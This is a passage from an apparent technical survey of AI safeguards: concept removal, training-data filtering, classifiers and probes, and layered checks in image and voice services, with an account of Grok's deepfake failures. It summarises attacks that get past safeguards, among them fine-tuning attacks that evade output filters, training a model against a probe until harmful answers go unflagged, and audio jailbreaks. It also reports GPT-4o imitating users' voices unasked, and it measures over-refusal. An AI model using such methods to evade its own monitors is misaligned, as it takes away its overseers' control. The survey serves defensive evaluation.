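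*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is one strong counterexample. It removed five topics from a model and then retrained it on facts about two of them. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a separate test on a single topic, the model was trained on ten questions and then answered only one of ten held-out questions correctly. The method appears to have prevented training on some facts from restoring others. However, the tests used small sets of well-known facts, and they don't show how the method would fare against an attacker with a large collection of texts on a technical subject.

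### Erased concepts that return in image generators

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found the same problem in image generators. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each edited model on other concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept before and after this training.

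| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Violence, hate and other unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD and EraseDiff remove a concept by training, and further training largely reversed the removal. UCE and MACE use a formula to rewrite the matrices that receive text (MACE then adds some training), and their edits held up much better. UCE's stable result on unsafe content is weak evidence, however, because it had removed little of that content in the first place. Its stability on other concepts doesn't mean they are gone, since Lu and colleagues recovered 71% of concepts from UCE by searching for them with learned embeddings.

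The erased concept sometimes appeared without being requested. Suriyakumar and colleagues removed cars and other objects from a model, fine-tuned it, then asked for an aeroplane and got a car. They also proved that, in a simplified, linear diffusion model, some of the concept returns whenever fine-tuning moves the weights even slightly in the directions that the removal had changed.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can have a similar effect. In *Erased but Recoverable*, the researchers removed guns from the model, then used three common techniques for adding a subject to teach it to draw a particular dog from four photographs. With ordinary prompts, guns came back in 24% of ESD's pictures after DreamBooth, 6% after LoRA and 10% after Custom Diffusion, up from 2%. One type of adversarial prompt succeeded 46% to 60% of the time, up from 20%. The success rate of another type, P4D, fell from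 47% to between 24% and 32%, so fine-tuning doesn't weaken an edit against every attack.

The paper's remedy, SHACE, leaves 30 of the model's attention heads (small units that pass information between parts of the input) unchanged during removal. These are the heads that ordinary fine-tuning alters least, chosen on the theory that later training tends to undo changes to them. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, guns appeared in 6% of SHACE's pictures, compared with 34% when the same method protected no heads.

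The theory explains only part of this gain. Protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, gave 4%, which is no worse than protecting the stable ones. The choice of heads did matter for adversarial prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads protected and about 40% with the others, but most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. According to the paper, SHACE also offers no guarantee when someone deliberately trains the model on pictures of guns.

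### Keeping the subject out of the training data

If later training can so often undo an edit, a developer may do better to leave the subject out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main test of this approach, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% to 9% of the documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents to the data for the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

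The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On biology questions used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, they scored no better than chance when they weren't given a list of possible answers. The researchers had to clean the multiple-choice version first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology text they had filtered out of the original training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering before any tampering, but it quickly failed even under the harmless training.

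A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can also read it. It matters more if the model can search for the passage and combine it with others. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage for hosted services, because the provider could connect a database of sensitive material for trusted users only.

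Data filtering resists fine-tuning much better than other safeguards do, but it is still cheap to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The paper's own experiments removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $47 to $79, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. An attacker's main obstacle is therefore likely to be finding the data.

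Actively suppressing a subject during training can increase the amount of data an attacker needs to teach it to the model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model then took one step, using some of the removed documents, that made it worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. RMU was applied in addition to filtering.

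| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression grows as models get larger, with little loss on general text. At the largest size, however, the model was somewhat worse at biology, the nearest permitted subject, than with filtering alone. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

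Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning in this study, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the filtered models withstood in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies differ in subject, model size and filter, but the test each used to decide when filtering had failed probably matters most. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical papers, and that score may improve quickly as the model picks up the papers' vocabulary and style. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require specific facts. Those questions are more relevant to concerns about weapons, but neither test measures whether a model could guide a person through a project.

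Both studies nevertheless either rank filtering above removal after training or find that removal adds little to filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found filtering harder to undo than RMU. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and the removal of single tokens took 13 times as many. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but notes that researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities. A developer who filters out a virology paper therefore can't know whether the model will work out the same facts from ordinary biology.

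### Classifiers and drifting probes

Fine-tuning a hosted model doesn't change the provider's separate classifiers, but it can change the text they classify. *No, of Course I Can!* reports a fine-tuning attack that succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku, producing harmful answers that evaded output filters. OpenAI paid a bounty for the finding, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

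Codes learned in fine-tuning could also weaken an exchange classifier, which uses the request to interpret a coded answer. If the model learned the code during fine-tuning, neither the request nor the answer has to explain it. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has a reason to check the training data and later conversations together.

Fine-tuning is a further problem for probes because it changes the activations they read. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this drift in four model families. He trained a probe on each base model using XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, then applied it unchanged to two models derived from that base: an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning.

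The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. In a simple geometric model, a probe that no longer lines up with this direction keeps only part of its power to separate the two groups:

- Share of separation kept = cos θ, where θ is the angle of rotation.

For 30°, that is 87%, but the probes kept 88% to 98% on the reasoning models, probably because some of the rotation was in directions the probes ignore. On the base models, a random unsafe XSTest prompt had a chance of about 0.88 to 0.93 of scoring higher than a random safe one. That chance changed by no more than 0.03.

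The probes still ranked prompts well, but their thresholds no longer gave the same results. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. An operator who kept the old threshold would have refused many more harmless requests.

Training can also push scores the other way. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model trained to lower its score on a fixed probe. The scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell, until the probe stopped flagging the harmful ones. In a separate run, the researchers kept updating the probe during training. A probe fitted from scratch to the resulting model still reacted to the word "bomb" in a sample answer. Customers of a fine-tuning service normally can't see the probe's scores, so they would find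 it hard to train against it this way.

Neither experiment used a customer's fine-tuning data, so the size of the drift in that setting is unknown. A provider can measure it by running labelled prompts through each new copy, and then reset the threshold or retrain the probe. Drift matters most where the probe is the first stage of a cascade, as in Anthropic's system. If the probe's scores drift upwards, more traffic goes to the second classifier and costs rise, while downward drift lets attacks pass without a second check.

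None of this helps once someone has the weights, because that person can run the model without the probe or any other classifier.

| Place | Attacker fine-tunes through the provider | Attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Unchanged | Gone, because the attacker doesn't run it |
| Trained refusal | Largely removable in 2025 tests; screening the training data weakens the attack | Removable in all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested |
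| Output or exchange classifier | Unchanged, but the model can learn to write answers that it misses; a probe needs a new threshold or retraining | Gone, along with any probe |
| Concept removal from a finished model | Can fail even after harmless fine-tuning, depending on the method | Usually cheap to reverse |
| Concept removal by filtering training data | Survived harmless fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* | Slower to reverse, but affordable for someone with the right data; no protection when the prompt supplies the information |

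## Image services: what each layer catches

The operator of a hosted image service keeps the model's weights, so it can check both the request and the finished picture. Most companies publish a single figure for the whole service, but OpenAI has twice published results for separate layers, for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025 and for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

### What the chat model's refusals added

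GPT-4o's image generator had three layers. The chat model could decline to start the image tool. If it started the tool, classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded picture. More classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies then checked the generated image.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of the two kinds of blocking alone, then with the chat model's refusals added. OpenAI used conversations in which outside testers had attacked the system, synthetic conversations based on its policies, and text prompts meant to resemble real use. The addendum gives scores for avoiding unsafe output (0.955 for blocking alone on the outside testers' prompts) and for avoiding false refusals (0.941). The table subtracts each score from one.

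| Source of prompts | Unsafe output, blocking only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | False refusals, blocking only | False refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe output but more than doubled false refusals, adding 5.3 points of false refusals for each point of unsafe output avoided. On the synthetic conversations, they added 11.5 points for each point avoided.

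On the real-world scenarios, the extra layer changed both rates by only 0.3 points, probably because fewer of those prompts were borderline. These scenarios also had the highest rate of unsafe output, about 7%. OpenAI gives no reason for this.

The chat model's refusals had the largest effect on violent, abusive and hateful pictures. On 1,266 prompts from outside testers, they cut unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised false refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. On 364 prompts for erotic pictures, unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and false refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in art and fiction but not photorealistic gore in certain contexts. The chat model refuses based on the prompt, before there is a picture to show whether the gore looks real, which may explain many of its wrong refusals.

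The chat model acted first in the live service, but OpenAI measured only what it added to the other two layers, so these results don't show how well it would have done alone.

At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic pictures of children, so it used a classifier to detect children in uploaded photographs. It also published figures for this classifier, which it had set to label doubtful cases as children. The classifier recognised 97% of 1,113 realistic pictures of children, missing about 33. Its precision was 80%, so it also labelled about 270 other pictures as children. It mislabelled about 206 of 919 realistic pictures of adults, probably most of them as children. Some adults would therefore have been unable to edit their own photographs.

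OpenAI chose to have its service refuse requests for the styles of living artists instead of using concept removal. The model could still imitate some artists by name.

### Two layers tested on the same pictures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of two layers, one that checks the prompt and one that checks the finished picture. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, generated a picture for each, and worked out which layers would have blocked it. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and its consensus was that 685 (22.0%) broke the policy.

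The image layer caught 87.3% of these pictures and the prompt layer 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%. The published counts also show how much the two layers overlapped:

| | Prompt layer caught it | Prompt layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

If the two layers made their errors independently, the number of pictures that both missed would be about

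- 685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20.

The actual number was 27, so the layers had a slight tendency to miss the same pictures. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures the image layer caught, but only 69% of those it missed. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the evidence of overlap is weak. The errors were close to independent, probably because one layer checks words and the other checks a picture.

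With only the image layer, 2.8% of the prompts would have led to an unsafe picture reaching the user, compared with 5.0% with only the prompt layer. With both layers, 0.9% did. The image layer is therefore the better choice if a service can have only one, although the service then has to generate every forbidden picture before blocking it.

### Fewer violating pictures, but harder ones

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which it reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI ran the same prompts in this mode, but the first run produced so few violating pictures that the company repeated prompts until it had 6,944 pictures.

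| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Caught by image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Expected misses if errors were independent | about 20 | about 56 |
| Unsafe pictures shown, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

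OpenAI attributes the drop in violating pictures to safe completion, which trains the model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, but doesn't explain why its classifiers caught a smaller share of the violating pictures that remained. The most likely reason is that thinking mode produced harmless pictures for the blatant requests, which the classifiers would have caught easily, and left the subtle ones. The prompt layer's sharp drop fits this explanation, since a harmful request that one model fails to recognise may also get past another.

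The share of unsafe pictures shown is the share of pictures that violate the policy multiplied by the share of those that both layers miss:

- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.94% ≈ 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.68% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%.

For every 10,000 adversarial prompts, thinking mode would produce about 1,530 fewer violating pictures, but users would see only about three fewer. Almost all of the reduction was in pictures that the classifiers would have stopped anyway. If thinking mode had avoided violating pictures at random, the share shown would have fallen to about 0.26%.

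The near tie is uncertain because 27 misses is a small number. The true miss rate for standard mode on prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.3%. Thinking mode still gives more users a harmless picture instead of a block, and if both classifier layers failed, 6.7% of these prompts would lead to an unsafe picture, compared with 22.0% in standard mode.

### Differences between subjects

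ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, uses two models called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both models and Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. An unsafe picture would have reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. Neither model's difference from Images 2.0 is statistically significant, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

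The failure rate for Images 2.0 here is nearly twice the 0.87% reported in its own system card. OpenAI doesn't say why, but a different set of prompts is a likely cause. Rates from different system cards are therefore not comparable, even for the same product.

The table shows Sunburst's results by subject. The fourth column, calculated for this report, is the number of blocked cases divided by the sum of blocked cases and unsafe pictures shown. This assumes that every blocked case would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, as OpenAI's labels imply.

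| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Share of unsafe cases blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 99% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 97% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 96% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 96% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 95% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
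| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 94% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 78% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 100% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 94% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

Only one in ten adversarial prompts for sexual content led to a safe picture, so protection depends almost entirely on the classifiers, which did very well. Most prompts about wrongdoing led to a safe picture, but the classifiers missed about a fifth of the unsafe cases. They may have done worse on wrongdoing because nudity is visible in the picture, while the harm in illustrated instructions depends on what they explain and whether they are correct.

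A bioweapons expert who reviewed test pictures from Images 2.0 found that a few were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. A text-only classifier can't detect words drawn inside a picture, so OpenAI wrote a biology policy for images and applies it to everything that enters or leaves the generator. OpenAI tested this check on 772 pictures and says its recall and precision were comparable to those of its text safeguards, but gives no figures.

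Some differences between the two versions come from very few pictures. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with one unsafe picture from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0 in a test of 193 prompts. The drop in extremism from 2.56% to zero would match a change from one unsafe picture out of 39 to none.

### What the 2026 figures leave out

Neither 2026 system card gives a false refusal rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a version became safer partly by refusing more requests that policy allows, as GPT-4o's image generator did.

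The tests also used fixed lists of prompts, while real attackers adapt. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the British security company Mindgard said it had got ChatGPT to draw violent and sexualised pictures with a harmless-looking request. Mindgard also said it found other ways to do so after OpenAI added safeguards. The prompt layer can detect little in a harmless-looking request, so only a check on the picture is likely to stop such an attack.

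OpenAI used its own grader. Judging each picture ten times reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. If the grader and the image layer both miss the same kind of unsafe picture, the test counts that picture as safe. The service then looks safer than it is, and the recall calculation omits the missed picture.

NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases. OpenAI's own rate for unsafe political pictures was below 1% for both new models. These results could both be right, because OpenAI counts breaches of its own policy, and a picture may support a false claim without breaching it. An operator with a stricter policy on political pictures can't rely on OpenAI's figure.

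### How Grok's safeguards failed

The image generator in Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows what can happen when several layers are weak. In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let users of the social platform X edit pictures posted there, including other people's. Users soon made sexualised images of real women and children. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million posts, or 41% of the total, probably contained sexualised images of women. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images, more than 23,000 of them showing children.

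According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI said its safeguards included input and output filters, such as classifiers that looked for key words like "child", and lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The companies said users got past the safeguards by describing what they wanted in innocent-sounding words.

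A keyword filter is easy to defeat in this way, and a list of known images can't match a newly generated picture. An output classifier checks the finished picture regardless of how the request was worded, so a good one should still have caught most of these images. The scale of the failure suggests that the check on finished pictures was weak or too narrow. The Commissioner did not measure each layer and concluded only that the safeguards as a whole were insufficient.

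To judge an edited photograph, a classifier also needs to see the original or the instruction. A picture of someone in a swimsuit may be harmless if the person posted it, but not if Grok removed the rest of their clothes. By June 2026, xAI had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, but was still developing a system that accounts for a prompt's context.

xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk because it trusted its existing safeguards. The companies began investigating on December 28, but xAI did not introduce new technical limits on Grok's public account on X until January 8. It extended them to its other Grok services on January 14. AI Forensics, a non-profit group, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the images it sampled around the turn of the year and in close to 10% by mid-January. Better classifiers can't take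 all the credit, because xAI had also stopped non-paying users from generating images through the public account.

X later reported that violations had fallen by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada replied that without knowing the original total, nobody could say how many remained. The companies have agreed to provide quarterly statistics on how well their safeguards work.

Two US states have since sued companies owned by Elon Musk over the images. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that Grok's system prompt told the model to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. If that is true, the companies had also weakened the model's own tendency to refuse. Virginia also alleges that users could still make such images through the separate Grok app and website after the January changes to X, but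 xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had applied the same limits to both. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

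## Speech and audio systems

Developers build voice assistants in two ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model answers in text, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. In an end-to-end system, a single model takes in sound and produces sound. An encoder turns the recording into numbers that the language model can process alongside text. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has been moving from cascades to end-to-end models.

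| Place | Cascade | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Any text classifier, run on the transcript | A classifier for recordings, or a transcript made only for checking |
| Trained refusal | In the text model | In the audio model, which has to recognise a harmful request in any voice |
| Output classifier | Can check each sentence as text before the synthesiser speaks it | Has to judge the speech, or text produced with it, while the user listens |
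| Concept removal | Subjects in the text model, voices in the synthesiser | Subjects and voices in the same weights |

A transcript leaves out tone of voice, the speaker's identity, background sound and small changes to the signal. Some of these losses hide harm, since a sexual remark may be acceptable in an adult's voice but not in a child's, and a recording of gunfire may contain no words. Transcription can also protect the system, because faint noise that an attacker has tuned to mislead an audio model may never reach a text model. Luo and colleagues describe a similar trade-off inside end-to-end models, where compressing sound into discrete tokens can discard cues that matter for safety, but keeping the continuous signal gives attackers more to manipulate.

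### Trained refusal of spoken requests

*AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio models, included a static test of spoken jailbreaks. GPT-4o Audio, an end-to-end model, refused 99.4% of them, and a cascade that transcribed the speech for GPT-4o refused 98.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also end-to-end, refused only 53.3%. On this test, the choice between an end-to-end model and a cascade evidently mattered much less than the model's training. But the attacks were already public, and OpenAI may have patched its models against them.

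Repeated attempts had produced very different results for GPT-4o. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), attackers randomly altered recordings of 159 harmful requests, up to 7,200 times each, and got harmful answers to 71% of the requests from OpenAI's real-time voice model.

Transcribing speech first can reduce or increase unsafe answers, depending on the attack. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS: Audio Endogenous Guarding via Internal Signals*, tested this with Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight model. On attacks staged as conversations between several speakers, unsafe answers fell from 42.5% to 3.2%. On a set that included disguised and multilingual requests, they rose from 16.7% to 31.1%, perhaps because clean text made the requests easier to follow. A third set showed almost no change.

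The widest comparison so far comes from Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless text requests into synthetic speech and tested ten open-weight models. The two defences were VoiceShield, an input classifier for speech, and a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. The last column gives the average time per request without a defence, including the time to prepare the recording and grade the answer.

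| Attack | Tries | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain spoken request) | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Jailbreak text read aloud | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 |
| Request framed as a story | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 |
| Request buried in harmless speech | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 |
| Varied voice, accent or language | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 |
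| Varied signal, such as pitch or noise | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 |
| *False refusals of harmless requests* | | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the jailbreaks that someone simply read aloud, but it barely affected the attack that searches over voices, accents and languages. That attack succeeds if any one of 20 recordings gets past both the classifier and the model. The number of tries alone doesn't explain its success, since the attack on the audio signal also had 20 tries and succeeded half as often.

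Averaged over the five attacks, VoiceShield lowered attack success by 9 percentage points and raised false refusals by 13.6. The defensive prompt lowered attack success by 20 points but raised false refusals by 29, so that the models refused almost half of the harmless requests. Both defences therefore lowered attack success by about 0.7 points for each point of added false refusals, and the table gives little reason to prefer either at a matched false refusal rate.

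Feng and colleagues argue that success rates alone overstate how practical an attack is. The search over voices took 75 seconds per request, about six times as long as the story framing. They regard the story as the more practical threat and the search as a better measure of the worst case. However, 75 seconds would not deter someone who wants a single dangerous answer. The delay matters more to an attacker with thousands of requests, and a provider could also notice the repeated attempts.

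VoiceShield itself added 0.14 seconds of delay. On requests that all ten models refused, it cut the average wait from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because the main model doesn't have to answer a blocked request. None of these results covers a commercial voice assistant, and synthetic speech may differ from what people say into a microphone.

### Harm that the model detects but does not refuse

A jailbreak could succeed because the model fails to detect the harm in a recording, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Liao and colleagues looked inside six open-weight audio models to distinguish the two cases. They trained a linear probe on each layer's activations at the end of the request to separate successful attacks from harmless requests. They also measured the probability each layer gave to a word that opens a refusal.

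In Qwen2-Audio, the probes separated the two groups increasingly well from the middle layers on, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero even in the last layers. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Kwon found the same kind of gap in text models under prefilling attacks.

The defence, AEGIS, uses the first signal to strengthen the second. (It has nothing to do with the method of the same name for erasing concepts from image generators.) It works in three steps:

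1. A small network reads the activations at a middle layer and gives a risk score g between 0 and 1.
2. If g passes a threshold, the system changes the activations h in several later layers: h′ = h + α × g × B(A(h)). A and B are small trained matrices, and α sets the strength.
3. The system raises α until the model meets a set criterion for refusing.

The original weights stay frozen. The first step is a probe, and the second acts like extra refusal training that switches on only when needed.

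Across the six models and three sets of attacks, AEGIS cut the average unsafe rate from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the researchers left the tested set out of training, the average was 2.6%, which is the better estimate for unfamiliar attacks. Some results were worse than this average. Voxtral Small, for instance, still gave unsafe answers to 13.2% of one set.

On a spoken version of XSTest, AEGIS raised the average false refusal rate by 6.3 percentage points, from 16.9% to 23.2%. Liao and colleagues call this increase marginal, but the rate roughly doubled for Gemma 4 E4B (10.8% to 21.2%) and more than tripled for Voxtral Small (3.2% to 10.9%). Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than XSTest produces, but the relative increase is large. The risk score does limit the increase. On Qwen2-Audio, false refusals rose by 5.3 points with AEGIS and by 21.9 points with a version that changed the activations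 on every request.

The risk score may partly respond to how an attack sounds. The harmful training recordings came from attack benchmarks and had features such as altered signals and several speakers, while the harmless ones were ordinary prompts in synthetic speech. The good results on unfamiliar attack sets make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The spoken XSTest also used synthetic speech, so it doesn't show how often AEGIS would refuse a harmless request from a noisy room.

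The low unsafe rates have two other weaknesses. The grader, Llama Guard 3 8B, missed most of the harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so it may have missed unsafe answers here. Also, nobody tested AEGIS against adaptive attacks, such as searching for recordings that lower its risk score.

### Checking a recording from outside

A classifier that works only on transcripts can't detect a child's voice or a gunshot. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) adds a classifier for the sound itself, which checks for the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, children's voices, and noises such as explosions or screams. In parallel, a speech recogniser produces a transcript, and a small language model labels it as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harmful content.

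Rules then combine the two sets of scores:

- A rule applies if s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound it lists and c_j ≥ τ_j for every kind of content it lists.

Here s and c are the sound and content scores, and τ is the threshold for each. One rule might block sexual content in a child's voice, and another misinformation in a politician's voice. An operator can change the rules without retraining either classifier.

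AudioGuard judged both sound and content correctly in 87.1% of cases on average, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3, the best of the general models used as judges. The gap was widest on speech that combined a risky voice with risky content, where they scored 83.2% and 35.7%. Nearly all of that lead came from recognising voices, as the two scored 93.6% and 93.4% on content alone. The general models also had to give the speaker's name in a fixed format, and some may decline to identify people by voice.

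Kang and colleagues report these results as accuracy and don't break them down into recall and false refusals. The English content set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless recordings. If the speech test has the same balance, 93.6% accuracy could describe systems that an operator would regard as very different, such as one with 100% recall and 12.8% false refusals and one with 87.2% recall and no false refusals.

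The figures are also inconsistent. On recordings made with the ElevenLabs voice generator, AudioGuard's accuracy is 79.0% on sound alone but 89.0% on sound and content together. A combined score can't exceed either of its parts on the same recordings, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

Accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. On the researchers' own benchmark, it averaged 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, but 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

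AudioGuard took an average of 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3, although the Gemini figure includes the time to send data over the internet. A delay of 1.4 seconds is acceptable for checking an uploaded file, but in a live conversation at 150 words a minute, a speaker says three or four words in that time.

### Stopping a voice in mid-sentence

A system has even less time to block live speech than streamed text, because the user hears each sound almost as soon as the model produces it. Holding back two seconds of speech for checking adds two seconds of silence before every reply.

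Voice matching suits these conditions unusually well. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an output classifier that stops the model from speaking in an unauthorised voice. The model was meant to use only preset voices made with actors, but in rare cases during testing it imitated the user without being asked. The classifier compares the speech with the chosen preset voice during generation and blocks the output if they don't match.

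In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. The tests included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model copied a voice from the prompt. Precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages.

Detecting a wrong voice is much easier than judging content, because only one voice is correct and a wrong one is wrong from the first syllable, whereas a dangerous answer may start with harmless sentences. However, the published tests don't include an attacker who adapts to the classifier. The precision also leaves room for many false alarms. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, 96% precision with full recall would mean that the classifier also stopped about 4% of the conversations with the correct voice.

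A service that lets customers clone voices can't use this method, because almost any voice may be legitimate. It needs a list of forbidden voices instead, which are harder to recognise. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple input filter that compared each sample recording with recordings of blocked speakers and substituted another voice if the similarity passed a standard threshold. The filter replaced permitted voices about as readily as blocked ones. A better recogniser or threshold might greatly improve the results.

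### Removing a voice from a speech generator

Modern speech generators can copy a voice from about three seconds of audio, even if the voice was absent from their training data. This makes filtering the training data nearly useless for protecting a particular person. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues retrained the VoiceBox model from scratch without recordings of ten speakers. The similarity between its output and those speakers' voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, where 1 is a perfect match. Filtering had worked well for dangerous biology because the model needed facts it had never seen, but in voice copying the user supplies the missing information with the sample recording.

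Kim and colleagues therefore trained the finished model to ignore certain voices:

1. Give the original model only a text, so that it speaks in a random voice.
2. Give the edited model the same text with a recording of a blocked speaker, and train it to match the random voice.
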